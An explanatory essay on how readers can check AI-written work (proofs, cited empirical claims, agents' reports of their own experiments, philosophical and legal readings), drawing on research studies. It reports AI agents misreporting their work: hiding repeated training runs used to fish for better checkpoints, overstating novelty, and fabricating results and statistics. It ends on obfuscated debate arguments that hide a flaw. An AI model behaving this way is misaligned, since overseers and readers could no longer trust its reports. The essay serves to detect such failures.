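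Human understanding is also a less dependable check than it may seem. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts how Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked for a computer check of one of his proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. After half a year, the check showed he was right. For a proof at the edge of a small field, the realistic alternative to a computer check may be the judgment of two or three experts.

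A certificate can even help people understand a result, because once they have it they know that the search for a simpler argument is worth the effort. The researchers who looked for easier refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis knew from the start that it was false. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that a certificate only starts this work, and that the companies have mostly left the rest to others. Their distinction between answers and solutions is partly a proposal about how to use the word "solve", but it reflects what many mathematicians wanted from these problems. In an interview before the proof, Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics.

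So a certified answer is enough for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true or to build on it, but understanding its ideas takes a proof that a person can follow. Alessandro Maria Masullo's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is in almost the opposite position to Alpöge's. He wrote a 900-page draft without AI, and Understanding AI reported in November that mathematicians were still checking whether it was correct.

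## Checking empirical claims and the sources cited for them

An empirical claim depends on observations that someone made elsewhere, so a reader has to follow the claim back to them. Lean can check a proof without this step because everything the proof depends on is in the files. To check an AI-written scientific text, a reader has to list the claims, trace each one to data, code or a source, check that the evidence supports the claim as strongly as the text states it, and rerun as much of the analysis as possible.

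### Tracing three claims

Suppose an AI system includes this paragraph in a report on school hours (the paragraph and its sources are invented):

> Research by Lind shows that starting school later raises pupils' marks. In the attached survey of 1,200 pupils, those whose schools start after 8:30 sleep 34 minutes longer than the rest. According to the national health survey, four in ten teenagers sleep less than eight hours on school nights.

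The reader looks up Lind's paper and finds that it followed 412 pupils at two schools that moved their start from 8:00 to 8:45. Average maths marks were 2 points higher out of 100 in the following year, but Lind had no comparison schools. The paper is real and relevant, but the claim about marks is overstated. It generalizes from two schools to schools in general and from maths marks to all marks, and it treats a before-and-after difference as an effect of the later start. The evidence supports a weaker sentence: "At two schools, average maths marks were 2 points higher in the year after a later start."

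The reader checks the 34-minute difference by rerunning the system's code on the survey file. The averages come out at 466 and 432 minutes, so the figure is right. The reader should also look at which pupils the code left out and confirm that someone carried out the survey, because the code would produce the same result if the system had made up the file.

The health survey gives a figure of 40%, so the claim about teenagers holds and the survey is good evidence for it. But the system got the figure from somewhere else, because a log of its work shows that it wrote the sentence before it opened the survey.

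A long report can contain hundreds of claims. A sensible reader first checks the claims that the conclusion depends on, then a random sample of the rest. If 10% of the rest were unsupported, a random sample of 30 would include no unsupported claims about 4% of the time, since $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$.

### How often cited sources support the claims

A working link doesn't show that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

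Some of the scoring rules may have made these results look worse. When a citation followed several uncited sentences, the software applied it to all of them, even if it belonged only to the last. A language model judged whether the cited page supported each sentence, and it counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate it.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (searches and similar steps) two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

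| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the decline to information overload. Another possible explanation is that longer searches lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, a long list of sources does not show that the claims are reliable.

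Other tests give very different percentages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the cited sources supported 78% of the claims made by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those made by Claude with search. The tests use different models and scoring, so none of these figures is a general error rate for AI citations.

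*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors to their origin in three open-source systems. In each system, several agents pass notes along until they reach an orchestrator, which assembles the report. Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Sentences with no citation counted as failures.

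A claim can fail this test and still be true. In AI-Q's reports, only about 31% of the errors were statements that went beyond what the responsible agent had read. Most of the others were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source that the agent had used. In reports from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, about 95% of the errors were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that didn't contain them, so exact figures are a good place to start checking.

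Sentences that combine several sources also deserve extra attention. Agents that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sampled outputs, while AI-Q's search agent, which summarised all the results of a search together, made mistakes in 62%. A language model also did this scoring, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

### Summaries that go beyond the paper

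The claim about marks in the invented paragraph is an example of a common error. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models summarise scientific abstracts and articles, then analysed almost 5,000 summaries to see how often they drew broader conclusions than the original research. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that the models produced inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases.

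They also compared AI summaries with summaries by people, using an odds ratio. If $p_{\text{AI}}$ and $p_{\text{human}}$ are the shares of summaries that contain broad generalisations, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}} / (1 - p_{\text{AI}})}{p_{\text{human}} / (1 - p_{\text{human}})}.$$

The odds ratio was 4.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract describes AI summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to generalise broadly, which is true of the odds but not of the probability. If 20% of the human summaries generalised broadly, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the AI summaries did, which is less than three times the share. That is still a large difference, but repeating the abstract's wording would overstate it.

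Broad generalisations are easy to miss because they look like normal scientific prose. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which leaves out how many people benefit and by how much. Scientists often write this way, and models frequently copy the style. A reader can catch it by checking the sentence against the original results to see whether it omits the population, the size of the effect or the uncertainty.

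In an article for Stuff (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee warn that asking a model for accuracy can backfire. They found Claude the most accurate of the models they tested, but newer models tended to do worse than older ones. PsyPost notes that the study used only a few types of prompt and mostly medical research, and that experts had written the human summaries.

The study is also too old to give error rates for the models of late 2026. Less systematic evidence suggests that related problems remain. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic says the model cites literature of "only shallow contextual relevance" and overestimates the novelty of minor variations. In Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*, a researcher who had Claude Fable 5 write a paper reports that the citations were real, but that the paper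 relied heavily on secondary sources and drew some doubtful conclusions from them.

### Citations attached afterwards

The claim about teenagers' sleep has a different problem, since its source supports it but played no part in producing it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model writes an answer it learned in training, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then cites any retrieved page that agrees.

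To look for it, they had Cohere's Command R+ model answer questions from retrieved passages. They then copied a few words from an answer into another passage and asked again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had marked the passage as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if it had cited the passage for something else.

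Their abstract refers to a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". This figure is the rate at which the model cited passages that the researchers had altered, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

The experiment also lacked a control to show how often the model would have cited those passages anyway. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with such a control, using a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

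In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model never cited those passages for the same claims. Khan and Bhuyan also made a looser count, using passages that an answer already cited elsewhere. With the added words, 79% to 90% of these still had a citation somewhere in the new answer. These high percentages don't by themselves indicate widespread post-rationalisation, because the figure was 100% without the added words, since Khan and Bhuyan had deliberately chosen passages that the answer cited.

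They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited sources detectably more faithfully than that model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

The prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain some of the words. The models might therefore have cited it because they were following the prompt poorly, rather than trying to justify an answer they already had. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and did not check individual cases by hand to tell the two explanations apart.

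A citation that an AI system adds after reaching a conclusion can still be good evidence for a claim. But it is risky to treat the reference list as a record of how the system weighed the literature. The system can leave out papers that disagree with its conclusion, and every paper it does cite will still support the claim when checked. To guard against this, readers need to search separately for contrary evidence.

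A reader needs access to the system to test whether a citation is faithful. Wallat and colleagues propose a condition that the reader could apply by changing the health survey's figure from 40% to 25% and asking the system to write the paragraph again. If the system still wrote "four in ten" and cited the survey, the survey was not the source of the number.

### How research agents report their own experiments

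Tracing is harder when the source is the system's own experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results of a test in which researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen.

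Both models struggled to make progress and began repeating almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If the scores for such a method follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Owen and Bye found the problem by reading the transcripts, in which Fable 5 had described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone with only the write-up could not have known how many runs there were. Once the researchers excluded gains from repeated runs, Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the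 figure fell to 15%.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. Both models barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human method in training and built on a partial version of it without mentioning this. The researchers noticed that it had searched the code for the method's name. Checking the listed references would not reveal this influence, because the source was not cited.

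In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents ran honest experiments but overstated their conclusions. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

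One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried some signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had also objected that six failed measures do not establish that there is no advantage. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

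Nguyen found this gap by checking whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. Rerunning the code would not have revealed it, because the experiments did fail. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. But this objection does not depend on their taste, since a seventh signal might have worked.

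Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments. Five times, a subordinate agent had made up or misreported results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught each one. Other systems may be less reliable. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the model sometimes fabricated research results. Readers therefore need the raw outputs, a record of every run, and someone who can judge what the results show.

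### When an experiment can decide

Some conclusions can be checked without an explanation from the system. For example, if a general-purpose model designs 100 proteins to bind to five targets, laboratory tests might show that 11 of them bind.

Laboratory tests matter because a good score on a computer may not carry over to real molecules. For this reason, OpenAI called computer-only tests "often of limited value" when developing a specialised protein model. But a given sequence will get the same result in a binding test whether the model reasoned well or picked it at random.

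The test shows only whether each designed protein bound to its target under that laboratory's conditions, not whether it would be safe or useful as a medicine. The 11% success rate is for one procedure on five targets, and judging whether it is high would require results from other methods on the same targets.

A successful test also does not confirm the model's explanation of why a design works. Suppose the explanation is that a positively charged amino acid at position 40 holds the target in place. Researchers could replace that amino acid with an uncharged one and repeat the test. If the protein bound just as well, the explanation would be wrong even though the design worked. If binding disappeared, they would have evidence that position 40 matters, but would still need to rule out that the change had made the protein misfold. Even a full explanation of why the protein binds would not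 show why the model chose that design.

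## Checking a philosophical argument or the reading of a text

No experiment or program can settle whether people have free will, whereas researchers can test whether a protein binds to its target and Lean can check whether a proof is valid. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions like the one about free will "conceptual", meaning that nobody has realistic access to the right answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering arguments.

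Many subjects mix conceptual questions with other kinds. A mathematician can check, for example, whether a set of conditions on a voting rule is contradictory, but whether a good voting rule ought to meet them is a conceptual question. Someone checking an AI-written essay can therefore start by separating out the logical steps, factual claims and quotations and checking them in the usual ways.

A reader who partly trusts the system's verdict on the rest is relying on its ability to judge arguments, which researchers have begun to measure.

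### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues think people can judge an argument more objectively than a conclusion, especially if they know what the argument is replying to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that the theory has problems when amounts of well-being are infinite. This objection is hard to dispute but not very central, and it is nearly irrelevant if Alice was discussing only finite cases. He could also object that people's moral intuitions sometimes depend on more than an act's consequences. This objection is more central, but it relies on intuitions that Alice may not share. Alice and Bob could agree on these assessments of both objections and still disagree about utilitarianism.

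The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people rated them, though not all six rated every critique. The main ratings run from 0 to 1:

- Centrality is how much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
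- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means.

The raters also scored irrelevant material and focus on a single issue, and gave each critique an overall rating.

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far a critique refutes the whole position. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that Z is true if either of them is. Z is then 75% likely. Disproving X would reduce this to 50%, so the centrality of an attack on X is

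$$\frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If the critique only makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes one-sixth of the position.

A critique can score 1 for correctness and still refute nothing if its claims are all true but irrelevant. An appeal to authority adds no strength. For example, the reply that most philosophers reject the separation of mind and body scores 0 for strength unless it also includes one of their reasons.

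### A bad rating with a careful explanation

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. In outline, the argument is:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated it highly, but three experts thought it almost worthless.

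| Rating | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The critique fails because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who rejects every moral claim could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. But that person could not accept premise 2, which implies that Aunt Dahlia's moral belief is true. Another critique in the dataset makes this objection to premise 2, and the same experts gave it overall scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

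Opus 4's explanation looks careful because it restates the argument and gives a reason for each rating. It even describes premise 1 as "grammatically descriptive", but then claims that the premise brings in moral content through the belief it reports. A reader who checked only whether the explanation was orderly and relevant would probably accept it. Cooper and colleagues chose one of the model's largest errors, but they consider it typical of how the model reached wrong conclusions without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt prevented some of these failures.

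### How close models came to the experts

For a reasonably clear critique, Cooper and colleagues combine the differences between a model's ratings and an expert's into one score, called a loss:

$$0.5\,d_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{centrality} \times \text{strength}} + 0.1\,d_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,d_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,d_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,d_{\text{single issue}}.$$

Each $d$ is the size of a difference, and "dead weight" is irrelevant material. On the Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper, the main rater, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on centrality times strength, and 1.0 on correctness. Its loss was therefore

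$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.73.$$

Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques. Measured against Cooper's ratings, Oesterheld's average loss was 0.139. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model in the study, had an average loss of 0.208, so its ratings were noticeably further from an expert's than another expert's were.

A loss of this kind partly measures how high a model's ratings are overall, so a model that ranks critiques well can still have a high loss if all its ratings are too high. A second loss therefore compares pairs of critiques of the same position. If the model ranks a pair in the same order as the expert, the loss is zero. If it reverses the order, the loss is the difference between the expert's two ratings. If it rates the two critiques equally, the loss is half that difference.

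Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. The model reverses only the first pair, so its average loss over the three pairs is

$$\frac{(0.9 - 0.5) + 0 + 0}{3} \approx 0.13.$$

On this measure GPT-5 scored 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. But the measure can hide serious mistakes. A model that gave the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would have no loss.

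Extended thinking made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's ranking loss from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the benefits do not carry over to philosophy.

### How far the experts agreed

Cooper and colleagues tested how much the ratings depended on the rater by having four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, while two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. They could revise a rating only for a reason related to the argument, not because others disagreed.

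Each person's ratings had an average loss against the group's final average of between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 after it. GPT-5's loss was 0.169, so its ratings were further from the final average than even the raters' initial, independent ratings. Some of the convergence may have been social, and each person's own ratings counted towards the final average.

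The discussions also support the idea that people can judge arguments without agreeing on conclusions. Raters who held opposite views on a critique's conclusion could still largely agree on how strong the critique was. Most large disagreements came from different interpretations of a text or different views on how much detail a refutation needs.

Three disagreements remained large. One was over a critique of the claim that lack of money does not reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone unfree if their government removed their legs at birth but not if they were born without legs, since neither person can walk. Four raters scored this critique from 0.35 to 0.78 overall, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

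The dataset has other weaknesses as a substitute for an answer key. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and nobody else rated more than 211, so a model's score mostly measures agreement with one person. The long critiques that the researchers wrote were nearly always strong, while those by models were disproportionately weak, so a model could score fairly well by recognising the style.

### Later models

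These results are for models from 2025. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the dataset to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The main score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, the best achievable score is about 85 because experts disagree.

The index combines this score with tests of consistency and decision theory. Scores rose roughly steadily from late 2024 to August 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on the rated arguments about a year later.

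The consistency test needs no expert ratings. For example, it can use the rule that a claim is at least as probable as the same claim combined with another. If a model gives a 60% probability that animals have rights, and in a fresh conversation gives a 70% probability that animals have rights and that eating them is wrong, at least one of its answers is mistaken. Any reader can try this with the main theses of an essay, though a model that passes may still be wrong.

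The correlation score does not show whether a judge is consistently too lenient. A judge who rated every critique 0.3 too high would still correlate perfectly with the experts. Such leniency matters to someone who asks a model whether an objection succeeds, and another study contains evidence of it.

### Counterexamples that people reject

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for counterexamples. For example, a stressed professional may hate playing poker, but poker is still a game, so the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" needs repair. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do this for 20 concepts, such as friend, expert and lying. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process started again.

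Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60%.

All five people and Opus 4.5 accepted the poker case. The proposed counterexample to a later definition was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this is not a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, partly because psychologists and game theorists classify make-believe as a game. That appeal to authority would not have strengthened the argument under Cooper and colleagues' rules.

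The people often disagreed with each other too. The usual measure of agreement between raters is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. One pair of people agreed on 78% of the counterexamples. But both rejected most of them, so they would have agreed on about 67% by chance, and $\kappa$ was only 0.34. Across all pairs of people it ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Between Opus 4.5 and the majority of the people it was 0.42, so the model was about as good as a person at telling better counterexamples from worse ones. Its standard for accepting them was just lower.

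The five people made 300 judgments in all, and 108 of them differed from Opus 4.5's. In 96 of those 108, the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. A given person agreed with the model about 47% of the time when it accepted a counterexample and 90% of the time when it rejected one. On this evidence, the leniency means that a reader can rely more on a model when it rejects an objection than when it accepts one.

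Repeatedly repairing the definitions did not help much. In the longest runs, models from three companies took turns for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. The accuracy of the definitions rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Many later repairs therefore responded to invalid counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald note that the definitions became more like lists of special cases.

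Opus 4.5 made these later judgments, so the true share of valid counterexamples was probably even lower. The researchers did not compare the results with people playing the same game, and some concepts may have no exact definition. Still, the length of a heavily qualified definition in an AI-written essay is not evidence that it has survived serious criticism. A reader can ask which real case each qualification is meant to handle.

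### Judging which research is worth doing

Researchers also have to judge which projects are worth doing, usually before they have any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

At first, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussing the proposals in pairs and keeping only strong preferences raised agreement to 68%. The final test has 92 pairs whose scores differ by at least two points, and the estimated agreement between researchers on these pairs is 77%.

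The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. This is barely distinguishable from chance, because a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs about 95% of the time. All the other models scored within that range, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

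The researchers' preferences don't prove which project would have succeeded, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have been right. But some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with research judgment. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when that question was removed, though on only 18 pairs.

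Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so extended reasoning can help with some judgments of this kind. It was the only model tested this way that improved both at comparing two proposals and at scoring them one at a time.

### What a reading of a text should include

A claim about what a text means is easier to check than a claim about free will, because the reader has the text. Suppose a judge rules that a ban on vehicles in a park does not cover mobility scooters. An AI system reads the opinion and reports that this judge interprets laws by their purpose rather than their wording. The system should provide three things to make this claim checkable.

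An AI that interprets a text should quote the passages it relied on, with enough context to show who is speaking. In a court ruling, the sentence "The ban exists to protect people on foot" supports the AI's reading if the judge is giving a reason for the decision, but not if the judge is summarising a lawyer's argument.

It should also give the best rival reading. For example, if the opinion also argues that nobody calls a mobility scooter a vehicle in ordinary speech, the judge may be following the wording and mentioning the purpose only as confirmation.

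Finally, the system should identify what would count against its reading. The scooter case doesn't help decide between the two readings, because the wording and the purpose both favour allowing the scooter. A better test is a case where wording and purpose conflict. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but keeping it out would not make the park safer. If the judge remarks that the ban would apply to ambulances until the council changed it, the system's reading is probably wrong.

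Interpretation also matters when an AI system criticises a text, since a critique may refute something the author did not mean. Cooper and colleagues' raters had to consider the plausible interpretation least favourable to the critique. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible meanings gets a very low score. The raters could not always agree on what a text meant, even when one of them had written it. For example, they disagreed about the main conclusion of a blog post by Oesterheld.

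### Reading judges' philosophies

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, studied readings of this kind on a larger scale. They used 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. For every opinion, three people with legal training answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind it. Each question offered two rival views, such as following a law's text or its purpose, and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say".

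Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, against about 41% expected by chance ($\kappa$ = 0.47). They agreed most often (76% to 81%) on questions such as text versus purpose, and only 51% of the time on whether an opinion favoured treating everyone identically or correcting for disadvantage. Models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and had trouble with many of the same questions.

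Every model's answers matched the annotators' more closely when it was given both opinions in a case together. The annotators had also read the opinions together, so the closer match may only reflect the shared conditions. Either way, a reader can easily give the model the opposing text as a precaution.

The third option was also useful, because every model chose it more often on questions that divided the annotators. For most models, the most common disagreement with an annotator was choosing the third option when the annotator had picked a side. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 more often picked the opposite side, so a confident answer from a strong model could still be one a trained reader would reject.

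The models gave only labels in this task, so a reader has no passage to check. A label that matches the majority of annotators still gives the reader some reason to accept it. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the labels could help predict a judge's answer in a new case. They combined a model's labels for the judge's earlier opinions into a profile, withheld the judge's name, and asked the model how that judge would answer the new case's main question.

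Accuracy without a profile had to be 50%, because the model received the same information for two judges who had reached opposite answers. Adding a profile raised average accuracy across ten models to about 62%, and the best model reached 71%. The labels therefore contained some information about how judges decide.

The models' memory of the cases interfered with their predictions. Without a profile, they gave the Court's actual answer 91% of the time, probably because they had seen these decisions in training. With a profile, they predicted dissenting judges correctly only 41% of the time, up from 9%. A model may also report the standard reading of a famous philosophical text, even when the passage in front of it supports a different one. The reader can guard against this by asking which words in the passage rule out the standard reading.

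### Checking an argument step by step

The claim about money and freedom shows how a reader can check a philosophical argument without an answer key.

1. **Reconstruct the premises.** The reader writes the argument as a short list and adds anything it needs but leaves unstated. Here, the first premise is that only active interference by other people restricts freedom. The second is that lacking money involves no such interference. The conclusion is that lacking money does not restrict freedom.

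2. **Find the premise that carries the weight.** The reader asks what would be left of the argument without each premise, and whether someone who doubted the conclusion would accept it. This argument needs both premises. The first looks like the controversial one, because it takes a side in a debate about what freedom is. The second is easy to overlook because it sounds like a plain fact.

3. **Look for the strongest objection.** The comparison of the two people without legs attacks the first premise, but it depends on an intuition that divided the raters. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made an objection that avoids this problem. If someone without the money for a ticket boards a train, the staff will remove them, and that is active interference. The objection accepts the first premise and attacks the second, so even a person who shares the essay's view of freedom has to answer it. A defender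 might reply that enforcing property rights is not the relevant kind of interference, but the essay would then need an argument for that. An AI system can suggest objections, or two systems can argue opposite sides, but the reader should not take a model's word that an objection succeeds.

4. **Compare independent raters.** Several people rate the objection for centrality and strength before they see each other's ratings or the AI system's verdict. They then discuss the large differences and record which ones remain. If models take part, the reader should use models from different developers, present competing arguments in both orders, and leave out the reader's own opinion.

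Independence is important because shared mistakes do not cancel out. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78.$$

If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Three runs of one model are likely to be closer to this case than to one where their mistakes are independent.

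If the raters still disagree after the discussion because they have misread the essay, its author can clarify it. But they may agree about what it means and differ over whether removing someone from a train counts as interference in the relevant sense. More ratings will not resolve that disagreement, and the essay then supports only the conditional conclusion that lack of money leaves people free if enforcing property rights does not restrict their freedom.

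## Giving people an account they can check

Every method of checking a conclusion eventually depends on a person who can find any fault. Whether an account helps with that depends partly on its readers. A team can test this by giving the account to some of them and counting the errors they catch.

### Why length defeats checking

Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps, and each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that they are all right is

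$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

A reader who checks any single step will almost always find it correct, even though the argument as a whole probably fails. For the whole argument to be right 95% of the time, each step would need about a 99.95% chance of being right.

Spot checks work well on a report with many unsupported claims, but badly on a long chain of reasoning, where one flaw is enough to invalidate the argument. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong, a reader who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

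A conclusion is much safer when several independent arguments support it. If any one of three such arguments would be enough to establish it, and each has a 70% chance of being sound, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is sound. It therefore helps to work out which steps a conclusion needs before checking any of them.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Someone who knows that a conclusion is false may still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments with debate. In this method, two sides defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. People played the debaters and the judge in the experiments, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the answer was wrong. Barnes and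 Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be the product of two primes, although nobody had found them. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than $X$.

The opponent can use a standard test to prove that the number has factors, so at least one claim must be false. But the opponent can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

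In general, the debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. They assert the claim in support of the answer, then repeat the process. After many rounds, a wrong answer rests on many plausible claims, some of them false. The debater does not need to know which claims are false, so an AI system rewarded for convincing arguments might learn to write this way without planning any deception.

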